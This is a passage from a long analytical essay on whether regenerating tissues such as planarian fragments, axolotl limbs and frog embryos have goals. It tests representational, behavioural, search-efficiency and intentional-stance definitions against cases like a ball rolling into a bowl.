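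Witchley, Mayer and colleagues (2013), in *Muscle Cells Provide Instructions for Planarian Regeneration*, traced many of these signals to muscle. They studied "position control genes", which are active in particular regions of the body and affect, or probably affect, what grows there. When they tested for 19 of these genes together, over 95% of the muscle cells in every region they examined had at least one active. The combination of active genes differs between regions, and they compare these combinations to satellite navigation coordinates. Stem cells do not carry this pattern.

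Their account of how a fragment regrows the correct end has several steps.

1. Muscle cells at any wound switch on the gene *wnt1*, which promotes a tail.
2. At a wound that faces the missing head, muscle cells also switch on *notum*, which inhibits Wnt signalling and so allows a head to form.
3. The rest of the muscle adjusts to the fragment's new size. In a piece of tail, muscle cells at the front start to express a head gene, while the activity of a tail gene retreats to the rear.
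4. The signals from muscle influence which cell types the stem cells produce in each place.

Experimenters can disrupt particular steps with RNA interference, which reduces the activity of a chosen gene. Suppressing *wnt1* makes worms grow heads in place of tails, and suppressing *notum* makes them grow tails in place of heads. *Two FGFRL-Wnt circuits organize the planarian anteroposterior axis* reports that blocking Wnt signalling also causes excess head tissue to form in uncut worms as they replace their old cells. The signals therefore help maintain the body as well as rebuild it.

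Nothing in this sequence compares the worm's present body with a finished one. Each muscle cell responds to nearby signals, and the overall pattern stops changing when the signals balance. A driver with satellite coordinates still needs a destination, but a flatworm's cells may not need a stored target form if location alone determines the right tissue for each place.

But the muscle pattern has some of the properties that Chis-Ciure and Levin find in the voltage pattern. Witchley and colleagues irradiated worms to kill their stem cells and then cut off their tails. The tail pieces could not grow new tissue, but their front muscle cells still began to express the head gene. Four days after the cut, 66% of these cells expressed the head gene and the tail gene together. The muscle therefore had part of the chemical pattern of a head, although no head was there and none could form. If a pattern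 could represent a head just by preceding and influencing it, the muscle pattern would represent one too. Electrical and chemical signals could both follow purely local rules, so the dispute about representation is not about which kind of signal is involved.

The voltage and Wnt signals also interact. Durant and colleagues cite earlier work in which SCH-28080 suppressed extra heads even after experimenters had reduced β-catenin, a protein through which Wnt signals act. Voltage is therefore more than a by-product of Wnt signalling. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* examines another influence, the direction of the worm's nerve cords, and describes cuts designed to redirect them.

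Rajcic and Søgaard hold that mechanistic accounts of regeneration need neither representation nor intention. For this they cite only a 2009 review, which predates the muscle experiments and the discovery of cryptic worms. Later work has greatly strengthened the mechanistic account, though Witchley and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew in detail how the muscle pattern re-forms after injury. Even so, a mechanistic explanation counts against representation only if it shows that no part of the mechanism plays the role of a thermostat's setting.

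### Extra eyes

Eyes provide a more direct test of whether a flatworm works towards a stored body form. The cells that build them form from stem cells across a broad area of the head and then migrate. In *Self-organization and progenitor targeting generate stable patterns in planarian regeneration* (2018), Deniz Atabay, LoCascio and colleagues used surgery to produce genetically normal worms with three, four or five eyes instead of two.

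In their explanation, signals from the body direct the migrating cells towards a target zone, while existing eyes take in cells that come near them. If the cuts move the target zone away from a surviving eye, new eyes can form in the zone while the old one continues to receive cells. The extra eyes lasted, and MIT News reports that they connected to the brain and produced the usual avoidance of light.

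This would be surprising if the worm compared its body with a stored two-eyed form. Flatworms can remove tissue, and they shrink surviving organs after a cut, so they should be able to remove an extra eye. Another experiment makes it unlikely that the surgery had changed the stored number of eyes. *Positional information specifies the site of organ regeneration and not tissue maintenance* describes worms that had four eyes because researchers had suppressed *notum*. When the researchers removed a rear eye, it had not grown back after 16 days, and the front eye on the same side had become larger than the other front eye. Removing a front eye enlarged the rear eye on that side, though by less, probably because the front eye could regrow.

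A worm with a stored target of four eyes should have replaced the missing rear eye, and one with a target of two should not have maintained four. The result makes sense if existing eyes compete for a limited supply of cells and new ones form only in the target zone.

*Nuclear receptor NR4A is required for patterning at the ends* describes worms observed for up to 21 weeks while the gene *nr4A* was suppressed. New eyes kept appearing further back as the cells' destination moved, while the older eyes at the front faded. Growth did not stop at two eyes or at any other fixed number. However, the suppression continued throughout, so it might have damaged a mechanism that normally detects when the body is complete.

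In *Single-cell transcriptomics and RNAi screening define a hierarchical program*, Scimone, Canales and colleagues (2026) identified genes needed at successive steps, from the first eye precursors to finished light-sensing cells. In *DDR and TMEM132 genes control progenitor targeting and regenerative assembly*, Place, Lo and colleagues (2026) found a gene that prevents migrating eye cells from maturing too early. It encodes a receptor for collagen, which in flatworms comes mainly from muscle, so contact with muscle probably helps the cells reach the right place. Neither result requires the cells to have information about the whole eye or the whole worm.

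The pharynx may be an exception. *Planarian stem cells sense the identity of the missing pharynx* reports that removing the pharynx increases stem-cell division and the production of pharynx precursors, while removing an eye has no comparable effect. Drugs that blocked cell division or the ERK signalling pathway prevented the pharynx from regrowing but did not affect the eye. In their 2026 study of new cells in the brain and nerve cords, Pellegrini and Reddien found no such specific response, though they acknowledged that some tissues may have one. Even if stem cells detect the loss, they need not store the form of a pharynx. An intact pharynx could, for example, release a substance that limits the production of its precursors.

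### What a salamander's arm remembers

Studies of salamander limbs show how cells can preserve information for years without storing the shape of a limb. In *Molecular basis of positional memory in limb regeneration*, Otsuki, Plattner and colleagues (2025) studied the axolotl's forelimb, which regrows only if cells from its front edge (the thumb side in a human arm) and rear edge interact. After an amputation, front cells release the signal Fgf8, rear cells release Shh, and the two signals help sustain each other. The genes for both signals are inactive in an uninjured limb, so the cells must retain their front or rear identities in another way.

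The rear cells do this with Hand2, a protein that controls the activity of other genes. They make it in the embryo and keep making a small amount throughout life. After an amputation, the level of Hand2 rises about sixfold, which enables the cells to produce Shh, and Shh promotes Hand2 production. When the limb is complete, the cells stop producing Shh but keep making Hand2 at the low level, and the process can begin again after another amputation.

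A grafting experiment supports this account. Grafting skin from the rear of a limb onto a wound at the front that has a nerve supply can cause an extra limb to grow. Otsuki and colleagues obtained an extra limb in three of six operations with ordinary skin and in none of six with skin in which they had disrupted the *Hand2* gene. When they repeated the experiment but disrupted a different part of the gene, an extra limb grew in five of six operations with ordinary skin and in none of six with the altered skin.

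They also changed the memory by briefly exposing front cells to Shh during regeneration. The cells began to make Hand2 and kept making it afterwards. After later amputations, these cells could produce Shh, as rear cells do. Changing rear cells into front cells was harder.

In the axolotl, as in the cryptic flatworms, a brief treatment caused a lasting change that affected what happened after the next cut. But in the axolotl, researchers know what the cells retain, which is only the side of the limb they belong to. So showing that experimenters can rewrite a tissue's memory is not enough to show that the tissue stores its final form.

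Cells also retain information about their position along the limb. In an experiment described in *Limb blastema formation*, researchers transplanted the growing tissue from forelimbs cut at the wrist, elbow or upper arm to the stumps of regrowing hindlimbs. Wrist tissue ended up at the ankle, elbow tissue at the knee and upper-arm tissue at the thigh. Limb cells normally form only structures further out than their own position, so an arm cut at the wrist regrows a hand and not another elbow. Retinoic acid, a chemical related to vitamin A, makes the tissue behave as though it came from nearer the shoulder.

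*The cellular logic of limb regeneration* (Cherubino and McCusker, 2026) describes a "molecular blueprint" in limb cells, a set of signals that establish where cells are, what they become and how they connect. A cell's position is information about that cell, not a plan of the finished arm. The form of the limb results from many cells responding to their positions and to one another.

### Where the two explanations make different predictions

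Both explanations predict that two-headed worms will stay two-headed. According to one, the tissue has stored the number of heads as two. According to the other, each end of the trunk keeps the signals of a body region next to a head, so each wound produces a head. Both can also account for the effect of SCH-28080, which might change a stored number or restore the normal difference between the ends. The return of *G. dorotocephala* to its usual head shape does not show which explanation is correct either.

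The cryptic worms are more informative. If they had all stored "two heads", nearly all of them should have grown two after the next cut, but fewer than a quarter did. If some had stored one head and others two, pieces of the same worm should usually have agreed. But Durant and colleagues found that neighbouring pieces could differ, and concluded that the outcome did not depend on a property of the parent worm. An ambiguous record could explain this if different pieces resolved it differently, but such a record would not specify how many heads to grow.

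The eye experiments are even stronger evidence for local rules, because the worms maintained an abnormal number of eyes and then failed to restore that number. But a worm might store its number of heads without storing its number of eyes.

Under a definition that requires a representation of the goal, regenerating flatworms and axolotl limbs do not, on present evidence, have the goal of producing a normal body. They contain lasting information about ends, sides and positions, but no known record of the finished form against which cells compare their present state. This classification is probably right about representation. It also fits the second standard for a good definition, since it implies that extra eyes may persist. An observer who assumed that the worm was working towards a two-eyed body would have expected the extra eyes to disappear.

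Under a looser definition, a representation could be any lasting state that precedes and influences an outcome. The voltage pattern would then qualify, but so would Hand2 in a single cell and the crease in the paper. The crease is clearly not a representation, so this definition is too loose.

An experiment that tested whether the number of heads depends on the number of wounds could overturn the conclusion. Researchers would first measure the voltage pattern of many cryptic worms and predict how many heads each would grow after cutting. They would then cut both cryptic and two-headed worms so that the pieces had one wound, three wounds or a continuous wound around the edge. In 2016, *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* listed how many heads a circular fragment would grow under different drug treatments among the questions that existing data could not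 answer. If the tissue stores "two heads", pieces from two-headed worms should end up with two heads however many wounds they have, and a piece that grows a third should later lose it. If local signals determine the number of heads, it should vary with the number and position of the wounds, and a third head should persist as the extra eyes do.

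## Do behavioural definitions separate a tissue from a ball rolling into a bowl?

A flatworm fragment might count as goal-directed because of what it does, even if it stores no record of a whole worm. Behavioural definitions ignore internal structure, so the lack of a record is no objection to them. A ball rolling into a bowl is a harder problem for these definitions, because it behaves in much the same way as the fragment.

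### Torpedoes, clocks and thrown stones

The behavioural approach owes much to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which proposed classifying any object, living or not, by how the changes it produces in its surroundings relate to the events that affect it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

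In their scheme, behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else in space or time. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, whatever its maker's purpose, because its movement has no final condition. The narrowest class is behaviour under negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal affects what the object does next. A snake's strike at a frog falls outside this class because it is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it once it has begun.

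The first step, the energy test, seems to exclude a ball rolling into a bowl because the ball's energy comes from whoever lifted it to the rim, which has little to do with whether the ball has goals. A flatworm fragment passes because its own cells power its regrowth. If the ball rests on the rim for a year before a light wind starts it rolling, the wind supplies very little of the energy. Whether the ball supplies the rest depends on whether we count the bowl and the Earth's gravity as parts of the object. A mousetrap also passes, since it supplies its own energy, and it always reaches the same end state, which is shut.

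Feedback is a better test, but it is hard to apply to a tissue from the outside. Growth slows as a fragment nears completion, but this would also happen if signals between its cells were settling into balance. With a torpedo, an observer can move the target ship and see whether the torpedo turns. The nearest equivalent in a flatworm is the surgery that moved the zone where eye cells collect, after which new eyes formed in the new place. This suggests that something guides the migrating cells, but it does not show that the worm as a whole corrects differences between its current body and a finished one.

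### Persistence and plasticity

Later writers looked for marks of goal-directed behaviour that people, animals and machines could share. Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, in the 1970s, settled on persistence and plasticity. Persistence is returning to a course towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is reaching the goal from different starting points or by different routes. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) recounts Nagel's example of the human body keeping the water content of its blood at about 90%.

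Persistence and plasticity are both measurable. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, quote definitions from the biologists Jong Gwan Lee and Daniel McShea. Persistence is how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity is how much longer the entity's path becomes when it starts further from the goal.

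The ball does very well on both. It returns to the bottom after every push, and its path is longer when it starts higher up. The result is less clear for a salamander's limb, because a limb cut near the shoulder has a longer path than one cut at the wrist if we measure the path in new tissue, but not if we measure it in time.

Nagel saw the problem with the ball and added a third condition, orthogonality, which Okasha finds "somewhat obscure". Roughly, it requires that the disturbance and the response be able to vary independently under simple physical law. When someone pushes a ball up the side of a bowl, its new position fixes the force that pulls it back. Losing water does not fix how much urine the kidneys produce in the same way, because that depends on a mechanism that could have been set up differently.

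Regenerating tissue meets this condition. The same cut leads to a new head in a normal flatworm and to a tail in one whose *notum* gene has been suppressed, so the wound alone does not determine the response. But if we described every molecule in the flatworm, its response would presumably follow from physical law, as the marble's does. The condition therefore separates the flatworm from the marble only if we describe organisms coarsely, in terms of wounds and heads.

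Okasha concludes that purely behavioural accounts have arguably failed, and gives two reasons besides the marble. First, behaviour does not identify a unique goal, as we saw with skin that scars. Second, a system can pursue a goal it never reaches, like a salmon whose home stream has dried up. An irradiated tail fragment may be a similar case. Its muscle switches on a head gene although no head can grow, but an observer who watched only its outward form would see no sign that it was making a head.

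Okasha would prefer to require an inner representation of the goal that helps to cause the behaviour. Failing that, he thinks we should accept that people project goals onto a mixed collection of processes that merely look alike. Regenerating flatworms have no known representation of the finished body, so their goals would count as projected. That may be right about the word "goal", but there is still an objective difference to explain. After losing half its cells, a sea urchin embryo usually makes a whole larva, while an ascidian embryo does not.

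### Flint's optimising systems

Flint's 2020 definition refines the same idea. An optimising system tends to evolve towards a target set of configurations from any configuration in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and continues towards the same target set despite disturbances. A bottle cap does not qualify because it keeps water in the bottle but does not bring back water that has escaped, so its basin is no larger than its target set. Billiard balls fail because moving one while they are rolling changes where they all come to rest. A satellite fails because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

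Flint measures an optimising system's robustness by how many kinds of disturbance it tolerates and how large those disturbances can be. He calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target set and leave it equally robust. Altering a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different spot in its valley. Flint places a tree between the robot and the ball, since giving it leaves of another shape would require changing the genes in all its cells.

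Applied to the cases described so far, the definition gives these verdicts.

| System | Target set | Starting points that lead there | What prevents it | Retargetable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Ball at the lowest point | Anywhere on the side | A barrier on the slope | No | Weak optimising system |
| Planarian trunk fragment | Worm with a head at the front and a tail at the rear | Pieces of many sizes and shapes | Radiation that kills the stem cells | Partly: octanol can produce lasting two-headed worms | Optimising system |
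| Sea urchin embryo | Larva of normal shape | A whole embryo, half of one, or eight cells pressed flat | A drug that blocks actin assembly | Not tested in these experiments | Optimising system |
| Ascidian embryo | Complete larva | An undisturbed embryo at any stage | Removing the cells that form tail muscle | Not tested in these experiments | Optimising system if undisturbed stages count; not if the test is cell loss |

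The target set for the planarian is deliberately broad. If it included only worms with two eyes, worms with extra eyes would be outside it and show no tendency to return to it.

The ascidian is a problem because Flint requires robustness to only some kinds of disturbance. He also counts a seed and a sapling as starting points in a tree's basin, and by the same reasoning an ascidian egg and a half-developed embryo are starting points in a larva's. A biologist can exclude the ascidian by deciding in advance to test for robustness to losing cells, but the definition does not single out that test.

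A deeper problem is that the clause about disturbances adds no further requirement. A disturbance moves the system from one configuration to another. If the new configuration is still in the basin, the first half of the definition already implies that the system will reach the target, and if it is outside, the definition requires nothing. The definition therefore describes only what mathematicians call an attractor, a state or set of states into which a system settles. *Defining optimization* notes that most attempts to define optimisation would include any system with an attractor, even though people are usually interested in surprising or impressive cases. An unevenly heated metal bar that settles to one temperature would qualify.

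Comparing the size of the basin with the size of the target set does not solve this, because both depend on which properties we record. If we record the ball's temperature as well as its position, the basin includes many temperatures and the target set only one, because a hot ball cools to room temperature as it rolls. The ball would then seem to be a stronger optimising system, although its behaviour has not changed. The comparison therefore fails the third standard for a good definition, which is that arbitrary modelling choices should not change the verdict.

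### Cells inside a larger field

Another behavioural account counts the ball as goal-directed and tries to explain what it has in common with organisms. In *Teleology*, McShea proposes that every goal-directed system consists of an entity moving inside a larger structure, or field, that directs it. A sea turtle, for example, finds its home beach by following the Earth's magnetic field. The field can guide the turtle wherever it starts, which accounts for plasticity, and however far it strays, which accounts for persistence.

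Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, describe three levels, with the goal-directed entity in the middle, the field that directs it above, and the mechanisms that let it respond below. The field must be outside the entity it directs, but it can be inside the organism. In an embryo, the entity may be a cell and the field a gradient of gene activity across the tissue. They also explain the persistence of two-headed flatworms as a lasting change to a bioelectric field.

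For cells in a tissue, this means the direction comes from their surroundings. The account fits flatworms quite well, because their stem cells and migrating eye cells respond to position signals from the rest of the body.

It explains less about the fragment as a whole. A piece of tail in plain water has no outside gradient marking where its head belongs, yet its muscle re-forms the pattern of signals to fit the smaller body. The turtle's magnetic field does not have to re-form in this way. Babcock and McShea could reply that each muscle cell lies within a field produced by the other muscle cells, since they allow the same structure to be a field at one level and a mechanism at another. But that would still leave unexplained how the field corrects itself.

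The account is also very broad. Babcock and McShea count a lake's sloping bank as a field that directs rainwater, and a population of Arctic mosquitoes as one that directs caribou. They accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, though only minimally, because it is so simple. But simplicity is a separate criterion from persistence and plasticity, which do not give the ball a low score. McShea's example of something that is not goal-directed, a helium atom carried in a moving balloon, suggests another criterion. He says that goal-directed systems need a delicate balance between direction from above and freedom to wander, but he gives no measure of that balance.

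Lee and McShea deliberately leave it to philosophers to decide where goal-directedness begins. Nahas and Sachs think this is reasonable for a scientific model, which can be useful without a sharp boundary, but they add that this is no reason to think the boundary is unimportant. Anyone deciding whether tissues are agents needs to ask whether a ball rolling into a bowl is goal-directed, though a biologist comparing how well two tissues recover may never need to.

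### How far a flatworm beats random search

A system that settles quickly into one of very few successful states, out of an enormous number of possible ones, might deserve more credit than a ball. Chis-Ciure and Levin propose measuring this as search efficiency:

K = log₁₀(cost of a random search ÷ cost of the organism's own search)

Efficiency can be measured in time, energy or number of steps. A K of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each additional point means it is ten times more efficient. Chis-Ciure and Levin chose random search as the baseline because it does not assume that intelligence must resemble that of humans or other animals. Their first example is an amoeba that crawls 100 micrometres to food in about 100 seconds. A randomly wandering cell would take around 17,500 seconds, so K is about 2.2.

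Their second example is flatworms that regrow their heads in barium. The calculation measures a search for helpful changes in gene activity and does not take the shape of the head into account.

1. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ between the adapted heads and normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that survival requires the right change in just ten of them.
2. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten items from 2,700.
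3. They assume that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination every 30 hours. Trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds.
4. The worms needed 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds. Dividing the first time by the second gives about 2 × 10²¹, so K is about 21.

They call the estimate conservative, because the random searcher gets to choose from 2,700 transcripts that did change instead of all 138,026 known coding sequences, and gets 100,000 cells working in parallel. (Their text also says that the worm avoids "ten-billion-fold" wasted searching, but their figures imply a factor of about a thousand billion billion.)

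The assumption of ten genes affects K much more than either of these concessions, and it does not come from the experiment. The same calculation gives a K of 8.6 with five genes, 3 with three, and 0.1 with two, which is hardly better than chance. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works and that getting nine of the ten genes right is no better than getting none right. If each change helped a little by itself, 100,000 cells could test all 2,700 transcripts in a single 30-hour round. The random searcher would then finish well before the worm, and K would be about −1.5.

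Protein folding shows that a high K does not require an agent. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the 1960s that the chain could not reach this shape by trying every possibility. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 can take three positions, the chain has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible arrangements, and trying them all at 10¹³ per second would take over 10²⁷ years. A small protein may fold in about a thousandth of a second, which gives it a K of about 38, far above the flatworm's 21.

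Suppose instead that each amino acid moves at random until it finds its correct position and then stays there. All 100 would be correct after about 13 rounds, or roughly a trillionth of a second. Against this baseline, the same protein has a K of about −9. Neither baseline is realistic, because the forces within a real protein make some positions more likely without locking them in place. But the score fell by 47 points between the two calculations even though the protein did not change.

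Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", and they require the random searcher to face the same constraints as the organism. But their constraints exclude only impossible moves. Forces that only make some moves more likely do not help the random searcher, so their effect counts as the system's efficiency, and they account for all of a folding protein's efficiency.

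The same effect raises the ball's K. In a bowl filled with syrup, the ball rolls straight down without overshooting. If the bowl measures 10 centimetres from centre to rim when seen from above, a walker that starts at the rim and takes one-millimetre steps in random directions needs about 80,000 steps to come within a millimetre of the lowest point. The ball covers the distance in about 100 such steps, so its K is 2.9, higher than the amoeba's. With steps of a tenth of a millimetre, its K rises to 3.9.

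K classifies far too many systems as agents to be a good test for agency. It may still be useful for comparing two organisms on the same task with the same baseline, since the difference between their scores then depends only on their costs.

### A sorting program that seems to plan ahead

The ball can't go around a barrier, and the philosopher William James considered that ability a sign of intelligence. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for it in a system too simple to contain any unknown mechanism. They took three standard methods for sorting numbers and rewrote them so that each number, which they call a cell, applies the swapping rule itself. In the simplest version, bubble sort, a cell compares itself with its immediate neighbours and swaps places with one if the two are in the wrong order. The researchers intended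 the row of cells to model organs arranging themselves from head to tail.

Rows of 100 shuffled numbers sorted themselves reliably. The researchers then froze some cells so that they could no longer start a swap. When other cells could still move the frozen ones, bubble sort left an average of zero cells out of order with one frozen cell and 2.64 with three. All three rewritten methods tolerated such damage better than the traditional versions, in which one central procedure moves all the numbers.

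The rows also seemed to take detours, sometimes becoming less ordered before becoming more ordered, which Zhang and colleagues call delayed gratification. Random wandering could produce the same effect, so they checked whether obstacles increased it. In bubble sort, their index of delayed gratification rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. In a second method, insertion sort, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. The third method showed no clear trend.

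A program that sorts numbers is a good test for false positives, and most of the behavioural marks produce one. The row of numbers has a tiny target set and an enormous basin, and it tolerates some damage. The search is also very efficient. Random swaps between neighbours would take on the order of 10¹⁵⁸ steps to order 100 numbers, while bubble sort took about 2,450, which gives a K of about 155.

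The detours depend on how we measure progress. Zhang and colleagues count how many cells are larger than the neighbour on their left. For example, the row 3, 4, 1, 2 has two neighbouring pairs in the right order. Bubble sort may swap the 4 and the 1, giving 3, 1, 4, 2, which has only one. By this measure, the row has moved away from its goal. But the total number of pairs in the wrong order, neighbouring or not, has fallen from four to three. Each swap in bubble or insertion sort reduces this total by exactly one, with or without frozen cells, so by this second measure the row moves steadily towards its goal, like the ball rolling into the bowl.

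The same caution applies to tissues. When a sea urchin half-embryo spreads from an open hemisphere into a flat plate before closing into a sphere, it appears to move away from its goal. Whether it does depends on how we measure the distance between shapes.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells that followed different methods. Cells with the same method tended to cluster during sorting, although no cell could detect which method another was using. On a scale where a random arrangement scores 0.5, clustering peaked at 0.72 in a mixture of bubble sort and a third method, selection sort, compared with 0.65 in a control where the two "methods" were identical. The researchers describe the cells as acting as though they had a strong affinity for one another. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that cells using the faster method reach their places first.

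They conclude that the rows show "the beginnings of minimal agency", but stress that "there is no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules. They point out that the cells never check whether a move has had the desired effect, so the apparent goal-seeking does not come from feedback. They think it is a mistake to aim only for low estimates of agency, because failing to recognise a system's abilities can mean missing medical uses and even treating it unethically. Those risks are a reason to investigate unfamiliar systems, but they are not evidence that such systems have agency. The detours and clusters show that behaviour can surprise the people who wrote the rules, but they are weak evidence of agency, because the detours disappear under a different measure of progress and a difference in speed may explain the clusters.

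### Damage to the working parts

Definitions based on persistence, plasticity or a basin of attraction all count the ball as an agent, and a measure of search efficiency ranks it above an amoeba. Definitions that specify the kind of disturbance are better at separating a tissue from the ball. Flint distinguishes between disturbing the thing a system acts on and disturbing the part that acts. A robot moving a vase can cope if someone shifts the vase, but cutting one of the robot's wires may stop it. He argues that a tree has no such division, because the whole tree both grows and does the growing.

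The same is true of a flatworm, whose muscle carries the position signals and is also among the tissues that a fragment must rebuild. Removing working parts therefore separates the cases well. A flatworm fragment and a sea urchin half-embryo usually make up what they have lost, whereas half a ball does not become whole and an ascidian embryo does not replace its missing muscle. But this test detects self-repair, which is different from having a goal. It excludes the robot, which Flint considers a clear example of a goal-directed agent, and it would also exclude people, who cannot regrow a lost arm.

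Retargetability is a better test of goals because it separates the ball in a bowl from both the robot and the thermostat, whose target anyone can change by turning a dial. The flatworm passes in part, since the two-headed form that octanol can produce is as robust to cutting as the normal one. However, a ball in a valley with two hollows can also be moved from one to the other, and a slight push is enough if it is near the ridge. Unlike this ball, the thermostat can be set to any temperature in a wide range, including ones it has never been set to before. Experimenters have switched flatworms between one head and two, and have produced tails in place of heads, but the unusual head shapes that octanol induced in *G. dorotocephala* did not last. So far, the flatworm looks more like a ball that can settle in one of a few hollows than like a thermostat.

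## Does treating a tissue as having a goal help anyone predict or control it?

Unlike behavioural definitions, Daniel Dennett's intentional stance makes having a goal depend on what an observer gains by attributing one. On this view, a regenerating flatworm has a goal if attributing it helps us predict the worm better than we otherwise could. Otherwise, we have no more reason to attribute a goal to the worm than to a ball rolling into a bowl.

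### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we work from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or a microchip. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it wants and believes, and predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if the beliefs were true.

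One of Dennett's examples was a chess computer. Nobody could predict its next move by tracing the current through its circuits, and working through its program by hand would take far too long. But a good player can often guess the move by assuming the computer wants to win. That assumption may be wrong, because a program with a bug may not play the best move.

For living things, natural selection takes the place of the designer, so biologists can say that hearts are for pumping blood. Using the intentional stance means going further and attributing a goal to the system. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) summarises Dennett's view that this is usually justified because it improves prediction and explanation, not because the system has some intrinsic purpose.

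Dennett illustrated the condition with a lectern. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we knew that already. Saying that a flatworm fragment "wants to be a whole worm" may add just as little. It predicts that the fragment will regrow a head, which anyone who has watched a flatworm regenerate would already expect.

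### Agents without brains

Levin and Dennett (2020) apply this way of thinking to cells and tissues in *Cognition all the way down*. They complain that biologists readily describe what cells do but refuse to attribute goals to anything without a brain, except as a teaching metaphor. They compare this to behaviourism, the school of psychology that avoided explaining actions by beliefs and desires. They point out that engineers have had a practical science of goal-directed machines since the 1940s, and argue that biologists should catch up.

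The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, quotes a definition of agency that doesn't require consciousness or understanding. Under this definition, an agent must have a structure that lets it use information to perform tasks, beginning with preserving itself, and adjust to its surroundings in ways that improve its prospects.

In a passage that Mind Matters (2020) quotes, Levin and Dennett say that single cells have goals about the size of one cell, while tissues, organs and anthills can "represent, remember and reach for bigger goals". According to El Dispensador's *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), they warn that people who treat cells as "dumb bricks" will fail to build organs for transplantation. But they also call cells "idiot savants" with no insight into their own talents.

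Bourrat and Barron find it surprising that Dennett co-wrote the essay, because parts of it read as though cells really have goals, whether or not it is useful to say so. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) had already argued that Dennett's later view of neurons fits badly with his earlier proposal to explain a mind by dividing it into simpler and simpler parts, until the parts were "dumb" enough to explain mechanically.

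### Control with the least effort

Levin has also proposed a version of the intentional stance for engineers, which he calls the axis of persuadability. A system's place on the axis depends on which kind of intervention gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge.

Levin puts mechanical clocks at one end of his scale because we can change what a clock does only by altering its parts, which requires knowing how they work. A thermostat is further along because we can change what it does by changing its setpoint. Next come animals, which we can train with rewards and punishments without knowing how their brains store the lesson. Humans are at the far end because we can change their plans with a good argument. Levin says that only experiments can show where a system belongs. If we place a simple system such as a thermostat too close to the human end, we will attribute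 hopes to it without predicting its behavior any better, and if we place a system too close to the clocks, we will try to manage every part ourselves.

This is sensible advice for choosing tools, but it has problems as a definition of agency. A system can be easy to control without having a goal. Someone can make a washing machine fill, wash, rinse and spin by pressing one button, without knowing how it works. The best intervention also depends on the result we want. An anaesthetic puts a person to sleep far more reliably than an argument does, but this does not show that people have less agency.

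A system's place on the axis also depends on what the observer knows. Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* similarly describes competency, a system's ability to solve problems, as having no single correct value. If agency works the same way, an embryo would become less of an agent whenever biologists found an easier way to control it through its molecules, even though the embryo itself had not changed.

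The same page attributes a tiny goal even to a bowling ball. Its example is an engineer designing a roller coaster, who has to provide a way up the hill but can leave the way down to gravity. This again makes the ball in the bowl goal-directed, though only slightly. Yet the page also defines an agent as a system that takes measurements, compares them with a setpoint and tries to reduce the difference. A bowling ball does not do this, and there is no good evidence that a flatworm fragment compares its body with a finished form.

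### An eye on a tadpole's gut

On its page, the laboratory uses an experiment on frog eyes to show how much cells can do when they receive the right signal. In *Transmembrane voltage potential controls embryonic eye patterning in Xenopus laevis*, Pai, Aw and colleagues (2011) started from two small spots that a voltage-sensitive dye had revealed in clawed frog embryos, in the region that forms the front of the nervous system. Membrane voltage there was about 10 millivolts more negative than in neighbouring tissue. The researchers marked the cells in these spots with a protein that changes colour under light, and later found the marked cells in the lens and retina.

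They then tested whether normal eyes need this voltage. At the four-cell stage, they injected RNA for an ion channel, a protein that lets ions cross the membrane, into the two cells that give rise to the eyes. The channel made the voltage less negative. With two unrelated channels, 48% and 46% of the embryos had malformed or missing eyes. Injecting the other two cells had no significant effect.

One of the channels worked by letting chloride leave the cells. When the researchers added chloride to the surrounding water, less could flow out, and the share of embryos with malformed eyes fell from 48% to 21%. The Goldman equation, which calculates a membrane's voltage from ion concentrations and how easily each ion crosses, predicts a change in this direction.

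The researchers also changed the voltage elsewhere in the body by injecting all four cells with RNA for a defective potassium channel, which interferes with the cells' own channels. About 20% of the embryos grew extra eye tissue, often only a patch of lens or pigment, and 7.5% grew a complete extra eye with a lens, a retina and a pigmented layer. Most of the extra tissue was in the head, but some eyes grew on the gut, and some eye tissue grew in the tail. A label injected with the RNA showed that this tissue came from the injected cells, not from eye cells that had migrated.

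Several further tests suggest that the voltage itself was responsible.

- Adding a second channel that made the voltage more negative cut the share of embryos with extra eye tissue from 20% to 2%.
- Embryos injected with a sodium channel were kept at four sodium concentrations. Extra eye tissue appeared at only one of them, 15 millimolar, which suggests that it forms only within a narrow range of voltages.
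- Blocking the channels that let calcium into cells when the voltage changes reduced extra eye tissue from 24% to 5%. Blocking gap junctions did not reduce it.

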